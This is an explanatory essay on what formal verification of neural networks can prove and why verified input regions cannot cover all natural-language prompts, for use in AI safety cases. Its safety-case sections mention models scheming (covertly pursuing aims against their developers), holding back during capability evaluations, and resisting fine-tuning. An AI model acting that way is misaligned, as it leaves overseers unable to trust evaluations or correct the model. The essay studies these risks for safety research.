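# Verified guarantees over bounded input regions and the open space of natural-language prompts

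## What a verified guarantee covers and what a claim of missing capability covers

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes until the function gives useful outputs. Verifying a trained network means proving that a property holds for every input in a stated set, whereas testing checks only the inputs that someone runs. Researchers have verified properties of image classifiers, aircraft collision-avoidance networks and a few small sentence classifiers.

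Developers of large language models argue that a model is safe to release because it cannot help anyone to build a biological weapon, say, or to break into a power station, however the person words the request. This inability claim resembles a verified property in that it applies to every input. So far the evidence for it has come from testing, but verification might supply a proof. Whether it could depends on which inputs, outputs and model a verified guarantee covers, and which the inability claim covers.

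### The form of a verification claim

A verification problem consists of a network f, a set of inputs X and a property P that the output should have. The verifier has to settle whether

for all x in X, P(f(x)) holds.

*Verified SHAP* (2026), a paper on explaining the decisions of neural networks, calls the condition that defines X the input specification and P the output specification. Together they make up the specification. The set X is the input region, and a successful proof is a certificate that covers every member of X and nothing outside it.

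A simple example is a network that reads handwritten digits. It takes a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers, and returns a score for each of the ten digits; the digit with the highest score is its answer. Suppose it correctly reads a particular image as a 7. The people verifying it pick a small number ε and let X be the set of all images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε. This set is a norm ball, meaning all points within a fixed distance of a given point, where the norm is the way distance is measured (here, the largest change in any one pixel). P is the condition that the score for 7 exceeds the nine other scores. A proof that P holds for every image in X guarantees that no noise, smudge or deliberate tampering within the ball will change the answer. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner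 and colleagues, 2025), the report on the field's annual contest, uses a problem of this kind, with one image and one ε, to explain what contestants have to solve.

Such a region can contain an enormous number of inputs. In one of the contest's benchmarks, the images are colour photographs with 3,072 values each, and ε is 1/255, one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. Each value can go down a step, stay the same or go up a step, so the region holds up to 3^3072 distinct digital images, a number with more than 1,400 digits. A person would take them all for the same photograph. The verifier computes limits that hold across the whole region instead of checking each image.

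Control networks often have far fewer inputs. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) work through a system whose state is two numbers, which one might picture as a pendulum's angle and speed. A network chooses the control action. To show that the system will settle at its resting point, they use a Lyapunov function V, a sort of artificial energy that is zero at the resting point and positive everywhere else. If V falls at every step and the system stays inside the region under study, it has to end up at rest. Here X is the square in which both numbers lie between −2 and 2, and P is the condition that one step removes at least a tenth of V, within a tolerance of one millionth. The verifier returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". The certificate does not cover a pendulum that starts at 3, which is outside the square.

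When a network has so few inputs, a region can cover a good part of all the inputs it will ever receive. The standard case is ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft, on which *Reluplex* (2017), an early verification paper, tested its method. The system consists of 45 networks of 300 neurons each. Each network takes five inputs describing the state of the aircraft, and the smallest of its five outputs determines the turn advisory. The contest still uses ACAS Xu, with ten properties across 186 problems. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished.

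How far one can trust a verifier depends on whether it is sound and whether it is complete. A sound verifier never declares a false property proved. A complete one, given enough time, always returns either a proof or a counterexample, which is an input in X for which P fails. PyRAT, one of the 2025 contestants, is sound, and it is also complete for networks made of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. SobolBox, another contestant, samples points from the region and searches around the most extreme ones, so its finding of "no violation" is high-confidence but unsound. The contest penalizes errors heavily, giving ten points for a correct result, zero for "unknown" and minus 150 for a wrong result. Any practical verifier must be able to answer "unknown" because the problem is NP-hard in general, as *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026)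 notes, and no known method solves every case in manageable time as networks grow.

### The form of an inability claim

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A prompt is a finite sequence of tokens. The model replaces each token with its embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the token as a point in a continuous space. From these embeddings it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats until the response is finished. Because of this random drawing, called sampling, one prompt can produce different responses, so a claim about what a model will never reveal has to be a claim about probabilities.

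The literature on unlearning has a formal version. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, chosen knowledge. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, start from a list K of pieces of knowledge that the model should keep to itself. For each piece k, they write Y(k) for the set of all responses that would reveal it. An ideally unlearned model M′ should then satisfy, for any query x and any k in K,

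Pr[ y ∈ Y(k) | x; M′ ] ≤ ε.

For any prompt the model receives, the probability that its response y reveals k is at most ε, which is now a small probability unrelated to pixels. The definition also requires the model's overall capability to stay about the same. Without that condition, a model that never responded would pass. A small ε is not always as safe as it looks. If ε is one in a million, someone who can sample a million responses to the right prompt may well get one that reveals k.

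The definition is hard to meet because it must hold "for any query", as an example from the same paper shows. The model is supposed to forget that the father of the author Hsiao Yun-Hwa is a civil engineer. Two earlier methods, one that retrains the model and one that screens incoming questions, suppress the father's profession when the question names the author, but both reveal it when the question refers instead to "a Taiwanese author known for leadership books". Across a set of such indirect questions, the two methods cut leakage by only 6.7% and 11.2% relative to the original model. The system that Kim and colleagues propose drafts an answer, looks up which forbidden items the draft resembles and rewrites it if it finds a leak. It cuts leakage by 69.2%, which leaves about three tenths of the original leakage on the questions they tried. They aim to satisfy the inequality for every query,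 but their experiments measure only how close a system comes to it on particular questions, and they do not prove it for the rest.

An older definition of unlearning does not refer to prompts. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) explains that the traditional goal was a model that behaves indistinguishably from one retrained from scratch without the unwanted data. Retraining a large language model is usually too expensive, and outside auditors cannot access the training data, so there is no retrained model to compare against. The field has therefore adopted a looser goal, that the model should no longer retain the unwanted content and should preserve everything else. Some methods do train on separate portions of the data, so that engineers can go back to a saved copy that was never trained on the unwanted portion. Qiu and colleagues count this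 as a verifiable guarantee, which it is, but it covers only the training history. The model might still infer the missing fact from the documents that remain. For hazardous knowledge, the definition that matters is the one with "for any query", because a person seeking a weapon can use the answer whichever document it came from.

### Inputs, outputs and weights compared

The two claims have the same logical form. If X is the set of all prompts and P is the condition that the probability of a revealing response is at most ε, the inability claim becomes a verification problem that nobody can currently solve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, concludes that current formal verification methods cannot give strong assurance about the behaviour of the most advanced systems. The reasons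 differ for each part of the claim.

The most obvious difference is the input set. In the digit example, somebody defined X as a range for each pixel and could make it smaller if the proof failed. X is centred on an image that a person has already labelled as a 7, and the certificate extends that label to images close to it. The set of all prompts has no centre and no agreed answer to extend. It contains requests in every language, in code, inside a story or spread over a long conversation, including ways of asking that nobody has thought of yet. Nobody can shrink it to make the proof easier, because the person typing the prompt may be looking for exactly the case that the proof left out. The set is finite, since models accept prompts only up to some maximum length, but it is so large that this is of little practical help.

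The output property is harder to decide for a claim of missing capability than for a verified guarantee. Anyone with the network can check whether the score for 7 is the highest by comparing numbers. The contest's organisers rely on this when two tools disagree. The tool that reports a violation must produce an input, and the organisers run the network on it. Deciding whether a response belongs to Y(k) can require judgement. If the secret is that a man is a civil engineer, it is unclear whether a response reveals it by mentioning that he designs bridges. The same problem arises for weapons when instructions are incomplete or contain an error only an expert would notice. Kim and colleagues use a neural network to score a draft for "leakage" and "no leakage", and software compares the difference with a threshold. A fixed, computable test of this sort is an oracle. Without such a test there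 is nothing definite to prove, and any proof will be about the oracle's verdicts, including its mistakes. K is also a list of facts, while many of the capabilities that worry developers, such as finding an unknown flaw in a piece of software, do not consist in reciting any fact that one could list beforehand.

A verifier's certificate holds only for the fixed weights it checked. A claim that a model lacks a capability often has to remain true after the weights change, most obviously when the developer publishes them and anyone can train the model further. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites work in which the best unlearning methods designed to resist such retraining withstood only several hundred steps of it. Filtering dangerous text out of the training data did better, and made one model more than ten times as resistant to learning about biological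 hazards as methods applied after training. A certificate for the original weights does not cover the retrained ones, whatever input region is chosen.

A verified guarantee and a claim of missing capability differ mainly in the set of inputs they cover, and most of the discussion below is about that difference. The discussion also covers the output property where it determines whether a proof is possible, and briefly mentions retrained weights.

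### How developers argue inability today

Without a proof, developers can put an inability claim into a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) describes as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the particular setting in which people will use it. The nuclear and aviation industries already use safety cases. The current form of the inability argument for AI goes back to *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024). A red team, which is a group that plays the attacker, first lists threat strategies, which are ways that a user, or the model acting on its own, could cause a catastrophe if the model had no restrictions. For example, a terrorist might ask a chatbot for complete instructions for a biological weapon. Testing that directly would be dangerous, so the red team designs a proxy task, a safer task that any model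 able to carry out the strategy could also do. The suggested proxy in this example is to answer more than half of a set of questions about bioweapon development correctly. The developer then tries hard to make the model succeed. If it still fails, the developer infers that the model could not carry out the strategy either.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that it is harder to show that a model lacks a capability than that it has one. One success demonstrates a capability, but a failure may only mean that nobody found the right prompt or that the model was holding back. Their remedy is fine-tuning, a further round of training, in this case on examples of people doing the proxy task. A verified guarantee would have to hold for every prompt, and fine-tuning offers a way around that requirement. Instead of searching for a prompt that would bring out the capability, evaluators alter the weights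 directly. If the model still fails, they have some reason to think that no prompt would work. The strength of that reason is hard to judge, because the model might be able to do the task by a route that the examples do not show, the training might go badly, or the examples might be too few or too similar. A sufficiently advanced model might even resist the training. Clymer and colleagues describe the assumptions behind the method as "currently not well understood".

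None of this matters much for a weak model. Clymer and colleagues recommend showing a margin of safety, meaning that the model also fails at much easier versions of the dangerous task. They mention GPT-2, a language model from 2019, as unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and it would be odd to demand a theorem for it. But they also expected the argument to stop working as models improved, and in some fields it has. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* records that several developers can no longer rule out a "high" risk of biological misuse on the basis of their own evaluations. The margin is gone where people would most like to have it, so a safety claim there now depends on the details of the inference.

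*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out, one inference at a time, the argument that an AI system lacks the capability for dangerous cyberattacks. It starts from a risk model, for instance that the system would let someone without security training find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to find a hidden string in a target system. The next inference, labelled substitution, goes from "the model fails the set of vulnerability-discovery tasks" to "the model performs poorly at vulnerability discovery". It holds only if the tasks and the test conditions resemble the real world. The template makes this condition a separate claim, for which the developer should offer expert opinion and experiments with human participants. Other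 conditions get no support. One is that evaluators have identified every important way in which a test can understate a model's abilities, which the template leaves "as an assumption unsupported by evidence".

Substitution is the step at which a finite test set stands in for all prompts. Let T be the list of prompts that the evaluators ran, with whatever tools and fine-tuning they added. They observed that the model fails on every prompt in T, but they need to show that it would fail on every possible prompt. The second claim does not follow logically from the first, so the evaluators have to judge that T is representative, and a hostile user has good reason to look for prompts that T does not represent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a public competition that found over 60,000 successful exploits against the safety guardrails of 19 AI products.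 This gives an idea of how many working prompts can remain in released products, though it is not direct evidence about missing capability, because guardrails restrain models that may well have the capability in question.

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims at odds with its developers' intentions. It argued that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to do so, and that Gemini fell short in tests. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months reviewing the ​case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They praised its clarity but found its key inference weak. The failed stealth tasks gave moderate support to the claim that the model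 does not robustly show such stealth on those tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment. The results for situational awareness were similar. The reviewers explain that the evaluations measure behaviour on specific tasks, while the safety claim concerns the absence of a capability inside the model.

The reviewers also had trouble with the output property, because the safety case did not define "severe harm". They had to supply their own thresholds, including losses above $1 billion from a single incident. They also doubted that severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, although nobody had hidden anything.

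A follow-up safety case, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), builds on DeepMind's and lists its known weak points. Many of them would defeat an inability argument that stood alone, so the new version relies on control, meaning monitoring and other restrictions around the model, and finds a strong case for removing the inability branch altogether. Only some developers can do this, because control arguments, as Clymer and colleagues set them out, assume that the developer keeps the weights secure. Once anyone can download a model and run it without the monitoring, its safety depends largely on what it cannot do.

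## How a verifier proves a property for every input in a bounded region

The region around one image of a handwritten 7 contains far more images than any computer could test individually, but a verifier can often determine in seconds whether a property holds for all of them. It calculates with ranges of values that cover all the images at once, and splits the problem into smaller ones when the ranges are too wide to give an answer. This works well on small networks and some large ones. Attention, the central operation of language models, makes it much harder.

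### Turning the property into a search

The claim that P(f(x)) holds for all x in X is false exactly when

there is an x in X for which P(f(x)) fails.

Verifiers work on this opposite statement. They look for a counterexample, and showing that none exists proves the property.

For the digit reader, the encoded problem consists of 784 ranges, one per pixel, and the condition that at least one of the other nine digits scores at least as high as the 7. The verifier can handle each of these nine rivals separately, trying to prove that the margin, which is the score for 7 minus the rival's score, stays above zero throughout the region. A guaranteed lower limit of 0.3 on the margin is enough for a proof, even if the true minimum is 2, but a lower limit of −0.3 is inconclusive because the true minimum could be on either side of zero. The difficulty is computing limits that are both guaranteed and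 close to the true minimum.

### Interval bounds

Bound propagation means computing such limits layer by layer, starting from the limits on the input. Its simplest form keeps one interval for each neuron. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give the rule for a linear layer, which computes y = Wx + b from a matrix of weights W and a list of constants b. If l_x and u_x are the lower and upper limits on x, the limits on y are

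l_y = W⁺ l_x + W⁻ u_x + b

u_y = W⁺ u_x + W⁻ l_x + b

where W⁺ is W with its negative entries set to zero and W⁻ is W with its positive entries set to zero. To make y as small as possible, the rule takes the lowest value of every input with a positive weight and the highest value of every input with a negative one. A ReLU unit, which replaces negative values with zero, turns the interval from l to u into the interval from max(l, 0) to max(u, 0). All this costs little more than running the network.

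The limits are always valid, but they can be much too wide, as a small example from the same paper shows. Let x₁ and x₂ both lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes their sum and their difference,

y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂,

and the next computes z = y₁ + y₂. The interval rule finds that y₁ and y₂ both lie in [−2, 2], and so puts z in [−4, 4]. But z is simply 2x₁, because x₂ cancels, and its true range is [−2, 2]. For z to reach 4, both y₁ and y₂ would have to equal 2. The first requires x₂ = 1 and the second requires x₂ = −1. The interval rule has no record that the two neurons share an input, so it combines worst cases that cannot occur together.

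This kind of error compounds with depth. If a network repeats the sum-and-difference step, two steps turn (x₁, x₂) into (2x₁, 2x₂), so the true range doubles every two layers, while the interval doubles at every layer. After 20 layers the true range is ±1,024 and the interval is ±1,048,576. In general, interval width grows roughly like ρᵏ, where k is the number of layers and ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the weight matrix with each entry replaced by its absolute value (here, 2).

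Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured the effect more or less by accident when they divided digit-reading networks between two graphics processors. To reduce communication between the processors, they used interval bounds for some intermediate neurons. With two layers of 256 neurons, the final lower limits agreed with those from a single processor to seven decimal places. With four layers they were off by as much as 5.6, and with six layers by 792. The six-layer limits were still sound, but a limit that is 792 too low is unlikely to prove anything.

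### Linear bounds

CROWN, a method from 2018 on which many current verifiers build, avoids much of this loss by keeping a formula for each limit instead of a number. Linear layers need no approximation, since one can substitute one linear formula into another. The ReLU units are the problem. If a unit's input y is never negative in the region, the unit just passes y on, and if y is never positive, the unit returns zero. Only when y can have either sign, so that its limits satisfy l < 0 < u, does CROWN have to approximate. It then encloses the bent graph of the ReLU between two straight lines:

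λy ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l).

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. The lower line goes through the origin and can have any slope λ between 0 and 1.

CROWN works backwards from the output. It writes the margin in terms of the last layer's neurons and replaces each ReLU with whichever line keeps the limit valid, given the sign of its coefficient. It then substitutes the previous layer's formulas and repeats the process until only the inputs are left. Terms can cancel during substitution. In the example, z becomes (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, and the limits are exactly −2 and 2. The result is a linear function of the inputs, and its minimum over a box is easy to find because each input can be set to one end of its range.

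With ReLU units in the network the answer is no longer exact. Take the same y₁ and y₂, but let the output be s = ReLU(y₁) + ReLU(y₂), and suppose the task is to prove that s never exceeds 2.5. The largest value that s actually takes is 2. Intervals put each ReLU between 0 and 2, so they give an upper limit of 4. In CROWN the upper line for each unit is y/2 + 1, so

s ≤ (y₁ + y₂)/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

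That is better, but it is still not a proof.

A refinement called α-CROWN tunes the slopes λ of all the lower lines, usually written α, together by gradient ascent to get the best final limit. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid line, so the result is sound wherever the tuning stops. Tuning wouldn't help in this example, which uses only the upper lines.

### Branch and bound

When the limits are too loose, the verifier can split the problem. In the example, it might first split on the sign of y₁. If y₁ is negative, its ReLU returns zero, so s = ReLU(y₂), which is at most 2, and this branch needs no further splitting. If y₁ is zero or more, its ReLU returns y₁ itself, but the upper limit on s is still 3, so the verifier splits again on the sign of y₂. If y₂ is negative, s = y₁, which is at most 2. If y₂ is zero or more, s = y₁ + y₂ = 2x₁, which is also at most 2. The three finished branches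 cover every possible input, so s never exceeds 2.5.

This procedure, called branch and bound, makes a verifier complete. Each split removes one undecided ReLU. Once none are left, the network is a linear function on each piece, and the verifier can compute the answer exactly. A tool can also split the input ranges, which works well for networks with few inputs, such as the five-input networks in the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu.

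A branch is useful only if the verifier uses its extra condition. Solving a separate optimization problem for each branch would be slow, so the leading tool, α,β-CROWN, includes the condition in the bound itself. Suppose we need a lower limit on a margin g in the branch where y ≥ 0. For any β ≥ 0, g − βy is no larger than g in that branch, so a lower limit on g − βy over the whole region is also a lower limit on g in the branch. The tool tunes β along with the slopes. The calculation is mostly matrix multiplication, so a graphics processor can handle thousands of branches at once.

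Results from this year's verification contest give an idea of how much splitting contributes. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools, including a deliberately basic one called SuperSimple. It searches for a counterexample by repeatedly moving an input toward a violation, and if that fails, it tries CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting. On the contest's main track, SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but it completed only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982. Counterexamples are often easy to find when they exist, and most of the effort in this field goes into cases where there are none.

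### Why complete verification can take exponential time

Each split can double the number of branches, so a network with n undecided ReLUs may need up to 2ⁿ branches. In practice, better bounds prune most of them. Probably no method can avoid this exponential growth in every case, because verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. *Reluplex*, the early verification paper that introduced the ACAS Xu problems, proved this by showing that a network can encode any instance of 3-SAT.

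A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can check this example clause, since ReLU(c − a − b) equals 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Adding up one such unit per clause gives a network that outputs zero exactly when the assignment satisfies every clause. A few more units rule out values between 0 and 1. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether such a network can output zero could therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, and with it every other problem in the class NP. Almost all computer scientists believe this is impossible, though nobody has proved it.

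If they are right, every complete verifier will take more than polynomial time on some networks. So even a complete verifier sometimes returns "unknown" when it runs under a time limit.

The theorem concerns the worst case and implies little about any particular network. One of the contest's benchmarks consists of 100 random 3-SAT problems encoded this way, with up to 100 variables each, and four of the tools solved all 100. It matters for safety claims that anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once, while a proof that none exists may rest on thousands of branches that only the tool has examined. Ladner and colleagues list having tools output proofs that others can check as a longer-term goal.

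### What attention adds

Language models are transformers, and a transformer contains ordinary layers of the kind described so far, plus attention. For each token, an attention layer computes three vectors, called the query, the key and the value. The score between token i and token j is the product of i's query and j's key, divided by a constant. A function called softmax turns the scores s₁, …, sₙ into positive weights that add up to one,

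aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)),

and the output for token i is the average of all the values with these weights.

A linear layer multiplies its input by fixed weights, but in attention both factors vary with the input. The product xy of two variables has a saddle-shaped graph, which no single plane follows closely. If x lies between l_x and u_x, and y between l_y and u_y, then (x − l_x)(y − l_y) cannot be negative, and multiplying out gives one plane that stays below the product:

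xy ≥ l_y x + l_x y − l_x l_y.

The same reasoning with the upper limits gives another:

xy ≥ u_y x + u_x y − u_x u_y.

When x and y both range from −1 to 1, the planes are −x − y − 1 and x + y − 1. At x = y = 1, the product is 1, which the second plane matches exactly, while the first gives −3. At x = y = −1, the product is again 1, but the first plane matches it and the second gives −3.

Shi and colleagues' 2020 verifier, the first for transformers, always used the same one of the two bounding planes. This was reasonable because both planes have the same average error over the box. But Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, point out that whether a proof succeeds depends on the worst input, not the average. Any weighted average of the two planes is also a valid bound, so their verifier tunes the weighting for each property.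 They report proofs for 85% of the instances that existing methods could not verify.

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, derive the same family of planes differently. The better of two lower planes L₁ and L₂ at any point is L₁ + ReLU(L₂ − L₁), so they can reuse the adjustable ReLU slopes from α-CROWN. They tested this on sentiment classifiers with one to six layers and a hidden size of 512, and on TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language encoder. The region was a ball around the embedding of one word in a sentence. The largest radius they could certify was only slightly larger than the 2020 method's with one layer, but up to 3.6 times as large with six. However, on movie-review sentences, the six-layer search took an average of 974 seconds instead of 11.

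Softmax is also hard to handle because every weight depends on every score. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, call it the reason that transformers are harder to verify than other networks, and they solve much of the problem. Suppose the verifier knows a range for each score and wants the smallest possible value of c₁a₁ + … + cₙaₙ, where the a's are the softmax weights and the c's are fixed numbers. If all the scores but one stay fixed, this sum either only rises or only falls as the remaining score increases, so the minimum has every score at one end of its range. That leaves 2ⁿ combinations, or 65,536 for 16 tokens. The minimum must also put as much weight as possible on the tokens with the smallest c. If the tokens are sorted from smallest c to largest, the scores are therefore at their upper ends before some cut-off and at their lower ends after it, and the verifier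 needs to try only n + 1 cut-offs, or 17 for 16 tokens.

The models are small image classifiers with a single attention block. One tells handwritten 0s from 1s, using 16 image patches as tokens. For pixel changes of up to 0.03, the method raised the share of correctly classified images that it could certify from 20.3% to 77.8%. With all ten digits the gain was much less useful, as the share rose from 3.3% to 12.9% even with pixel changes limited to 0.02.

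Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also prove that no method that uses only the score ranges can do better. Any improvement has to use how the scores depend on each other and on the values. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, also attributes the difficulty to this dependence and argues that softmax does not make certification hard. He shows that one can compute the exact worst case for a single attention head in polynomial time if the query is fixed, but that the problem is NP-hard with as few as two tokens if the query varies along with the keys. The quick sorting method for softmax is good evidence for Ataei's view, although the two papers sound opposed.

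Ataei also shows that any method that bounds one operation at a time, as CROWN does, must add up the worst cases for each operation, even if no single input produces them all. The interval [−4, 4] had the same problem. His method bounds the scores and the values jointly. It gave tighter bounds than CROWN on every attention head of GPT-2, but these bounds apply to each head separately, not to the whole model.

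That leaves layer normalization, which rescales each token's vector by subtracting the mean of its entries and dividing by their standard deviation. The divisor depends on the input, so the verifier has to bound a quotient of two varying quantities. Most of this work avoids that problem. The contest's vision transformers use batch normalization, which in a finished network multiplies by and adds fixed numbers. Liu and colleagues leave out the division, and Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi's models have no layer normalization. These simplifications are sensible for research, but the resulting transformers are easier to verify than the language models people use, because of their design as well as their size.

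### The state of the art in 2026

The 2026 contest had 24 benchmarks in its main track and six in an extended track. The table shows how the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, did on four of the main-track benchmarks. "Solved" includes both proofs and counterexamples.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Property | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | Ten rules about the turn advisory, each over a range of flight situations | 186 of 186 (139 proofs, 47 counterexamples) |
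| safeNLP (sentence classifiers) | 4,000 | 30 | Every point in a box around a sentence's variants gets the "positive" label | 1,080 of 1,080 (418 proofs, 662 counterexamples) |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | The label stays the same when every pixel value may change by up to 1/255 | 123 of 200 (all proofs) |
| VGGNet16 (image classifier) | 138 million | 150,528 | The label stays the same when between one and all of the pixel values may change | 18 of 18 (all proofs) |

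Three tools now solve all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of 116 seconds each, including those that once took days. In the safeNLP row, the perfect score means that the verifier solved every case, not that the networks were robust. In 61% of the cases, it found a point in the box that the network misclassified, even though the networks had been trained for this kind of robustness.

The last two rows show that parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. VGGNet16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the largest of the vision transformers, yet the winner solved every VGGNet16 problem and only 61.5% of the vision-transformer problems. Some of the VGGNet16 problems change a single pixel, which probably leaves few ReLUs undecided, while every vision-transformer problem changes all 3,072 values. The vision-transformer benchmark also excludes problems that a simple method could prove.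 Another benchmark in the contest includes image generators with up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, and α,β-CROWN solved 20 of its 21 problems. If a network has few enough inputs, the region can even cover everything it will ever receive. In a benchmark on control systems with two to six state variables, the region is the entire bounded state space, and the winner solved all 12 problems.

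One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems. This would be a large advance, but there is reason to doubt it, because ten of ACT's results on other benchmarks were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The vision-transformer set can reveal few such errors because its designers had removed nearly all the cases with a counterexample. Like other software, verifiers have bugs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 such results in the main track, and even the winner had one.

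Vibecheck, the runner-up, had none. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. It settled 3,108 problems, compared with 3,164 for the winner. Writing a competitive verifier evidently takes much less work than it used to, which should help with every limit that comes from engineering.

None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe involves a model that generates text, though they have yet to publish descriptions of a few, including smart_turn_multimodal_2026. The closest is safeNLP, in which a separate language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers and a small classifier with one hidden layer takes 30 of those numbers as input. The certificate covers the classifier but not the language model.

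### What more hardware would change

Memory is an immediate limit on verification. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted a technique from the training of large models, in which each of several processors stores a share of the weights and collects the rest only when it needs them. For CROWN without splitting, this cut peak memory on wide networks by 34% to 39% with two processors, and the bounds were identical to the last bit. With branch and bound, this reduction disappeared because the adjustable slopes take up far more memory than the weights. For one digit-reading network with 1.5 megabytes of weights, the slopes needed about 1.5 gigabytes, since the tool keeps a separate set for every branch it is working on. For an image network with 95 megabytes of weights, they needed more than four gigabytes. Dividing the slopes among processors is the obvious next step, and nothing in principle prevents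 it.

Kaulen trained six image classifiers specifically to be easy to verify and gave α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness problems. It failed to finish 2,994 of them. Ten times as much hardware would settle some of these, but where the number of branches doubles with each undecided ReLU, it would handle only three or four more undecided ReLUs. Training for verifiability also reduces accuracy. The classifier that did best on small photographs with changes of up to 2/255 was right on 83.5% of them, and the verifier could certify 66.0%. For a model of the same design trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

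Unlimited memory and time would remove these obstacles. A ReLU network has finitely many combinations of active and inactive units, so branch and bound always finishes. For attention, splitting the region into ever smaller boxes makes the bounds arbitrarily tight, which is enough to prove any property that holds with some margin. One could even skip the bounds and run a language model on every prompt it accepts, since there are finitely many. For idealized transformers that accept prompts of any length, no algorithm can decide every such question.

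Rounding would still be a problem, because most proofs treat the network as a function of exact real numbers, while the computer that runs it rounds at every step, in a way that depends on the processor and the software. The actual result for a case very close to the boundary can therefore differ from the proved one. As a compromise, the contest awards points for a counterexample that breaks the output condition only within a tolerance of 0.0001, but the organisers do not count it as a refutation of another tool's proof. PyRAT, another contestant, allows for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, so the gap can be narrowed with some loss of precision.

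People would still have to write the specification, whatever the hardware. In every benchmark, a person defined the region as ranges of numbers and the property as inequalities between outputs. For text, the easiest regions to define are lists, such as the permitted synonyms for each word of a sentence. For dangerous responses, someone would also have to supply the oracle, the test that decides which responses count as dangerous.

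## Why verified regions do not add up to all prompts

If a verifier can prove a property for every sentence that a list of synonyms allows, a developer might try to cover all prompts by certifying one region after another. Whether this can work depends less on the vast number of prompts than on how tokens interact inside the model and whether behaviour in one region is evidence about behaviour in another.

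### Counting prompts and certificates

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^10, or 10^50, prompts of exactly ten tokens, about the length of a short question. A certificate that allows eight choices at each position, the original token and seven substitutes, covers 8^10 of them, or about 10^9. Even if no two certificates overlap, covering all the ten-token prompts takes about 10^41 certificates. A computer that produced a billion certificates per second would need 10^32 seconds, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. Each additional token multiplies the number of certificates by 12,500. Most of these prompts are gibberish, but a prover cannot skip them, because a model may respond to a string that no person would think to write.

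The calculation assumes that every certificate is small, but a single pass of bound propagation can cover 3^3072 images. For text, a verifier could draw a box in embedding space large enough to contain all 100,000 token embeddings, use that box at every position, and get valid limits for all 10^50 prompts at once. The number of prompts therefore doesn't by itself rule out covering them all, but the limits for a model of any depth would be far too loose to prove anything.

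For a very simple model, one can even get an exact answer for every prompt. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, study when it is feasible to certify that no prompt in a stated set makes a model leak protected content. Take a model with one attention head that chooses between two outputs, "leak" and "no leak", and suppose that a fixed token at the end supplies the query. The model leaks if

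c + A/B > 0,

where c is a constant, and A and B are sums with one term for each token in the prompt. B is always positive, so the condition is the same as cB + A > 0, and the left side is again a sum with one term per token. To find the worst prompt, the verifier picks the worst token at each position separately. For ten positions that takes a million evaluations instead of 10^50.

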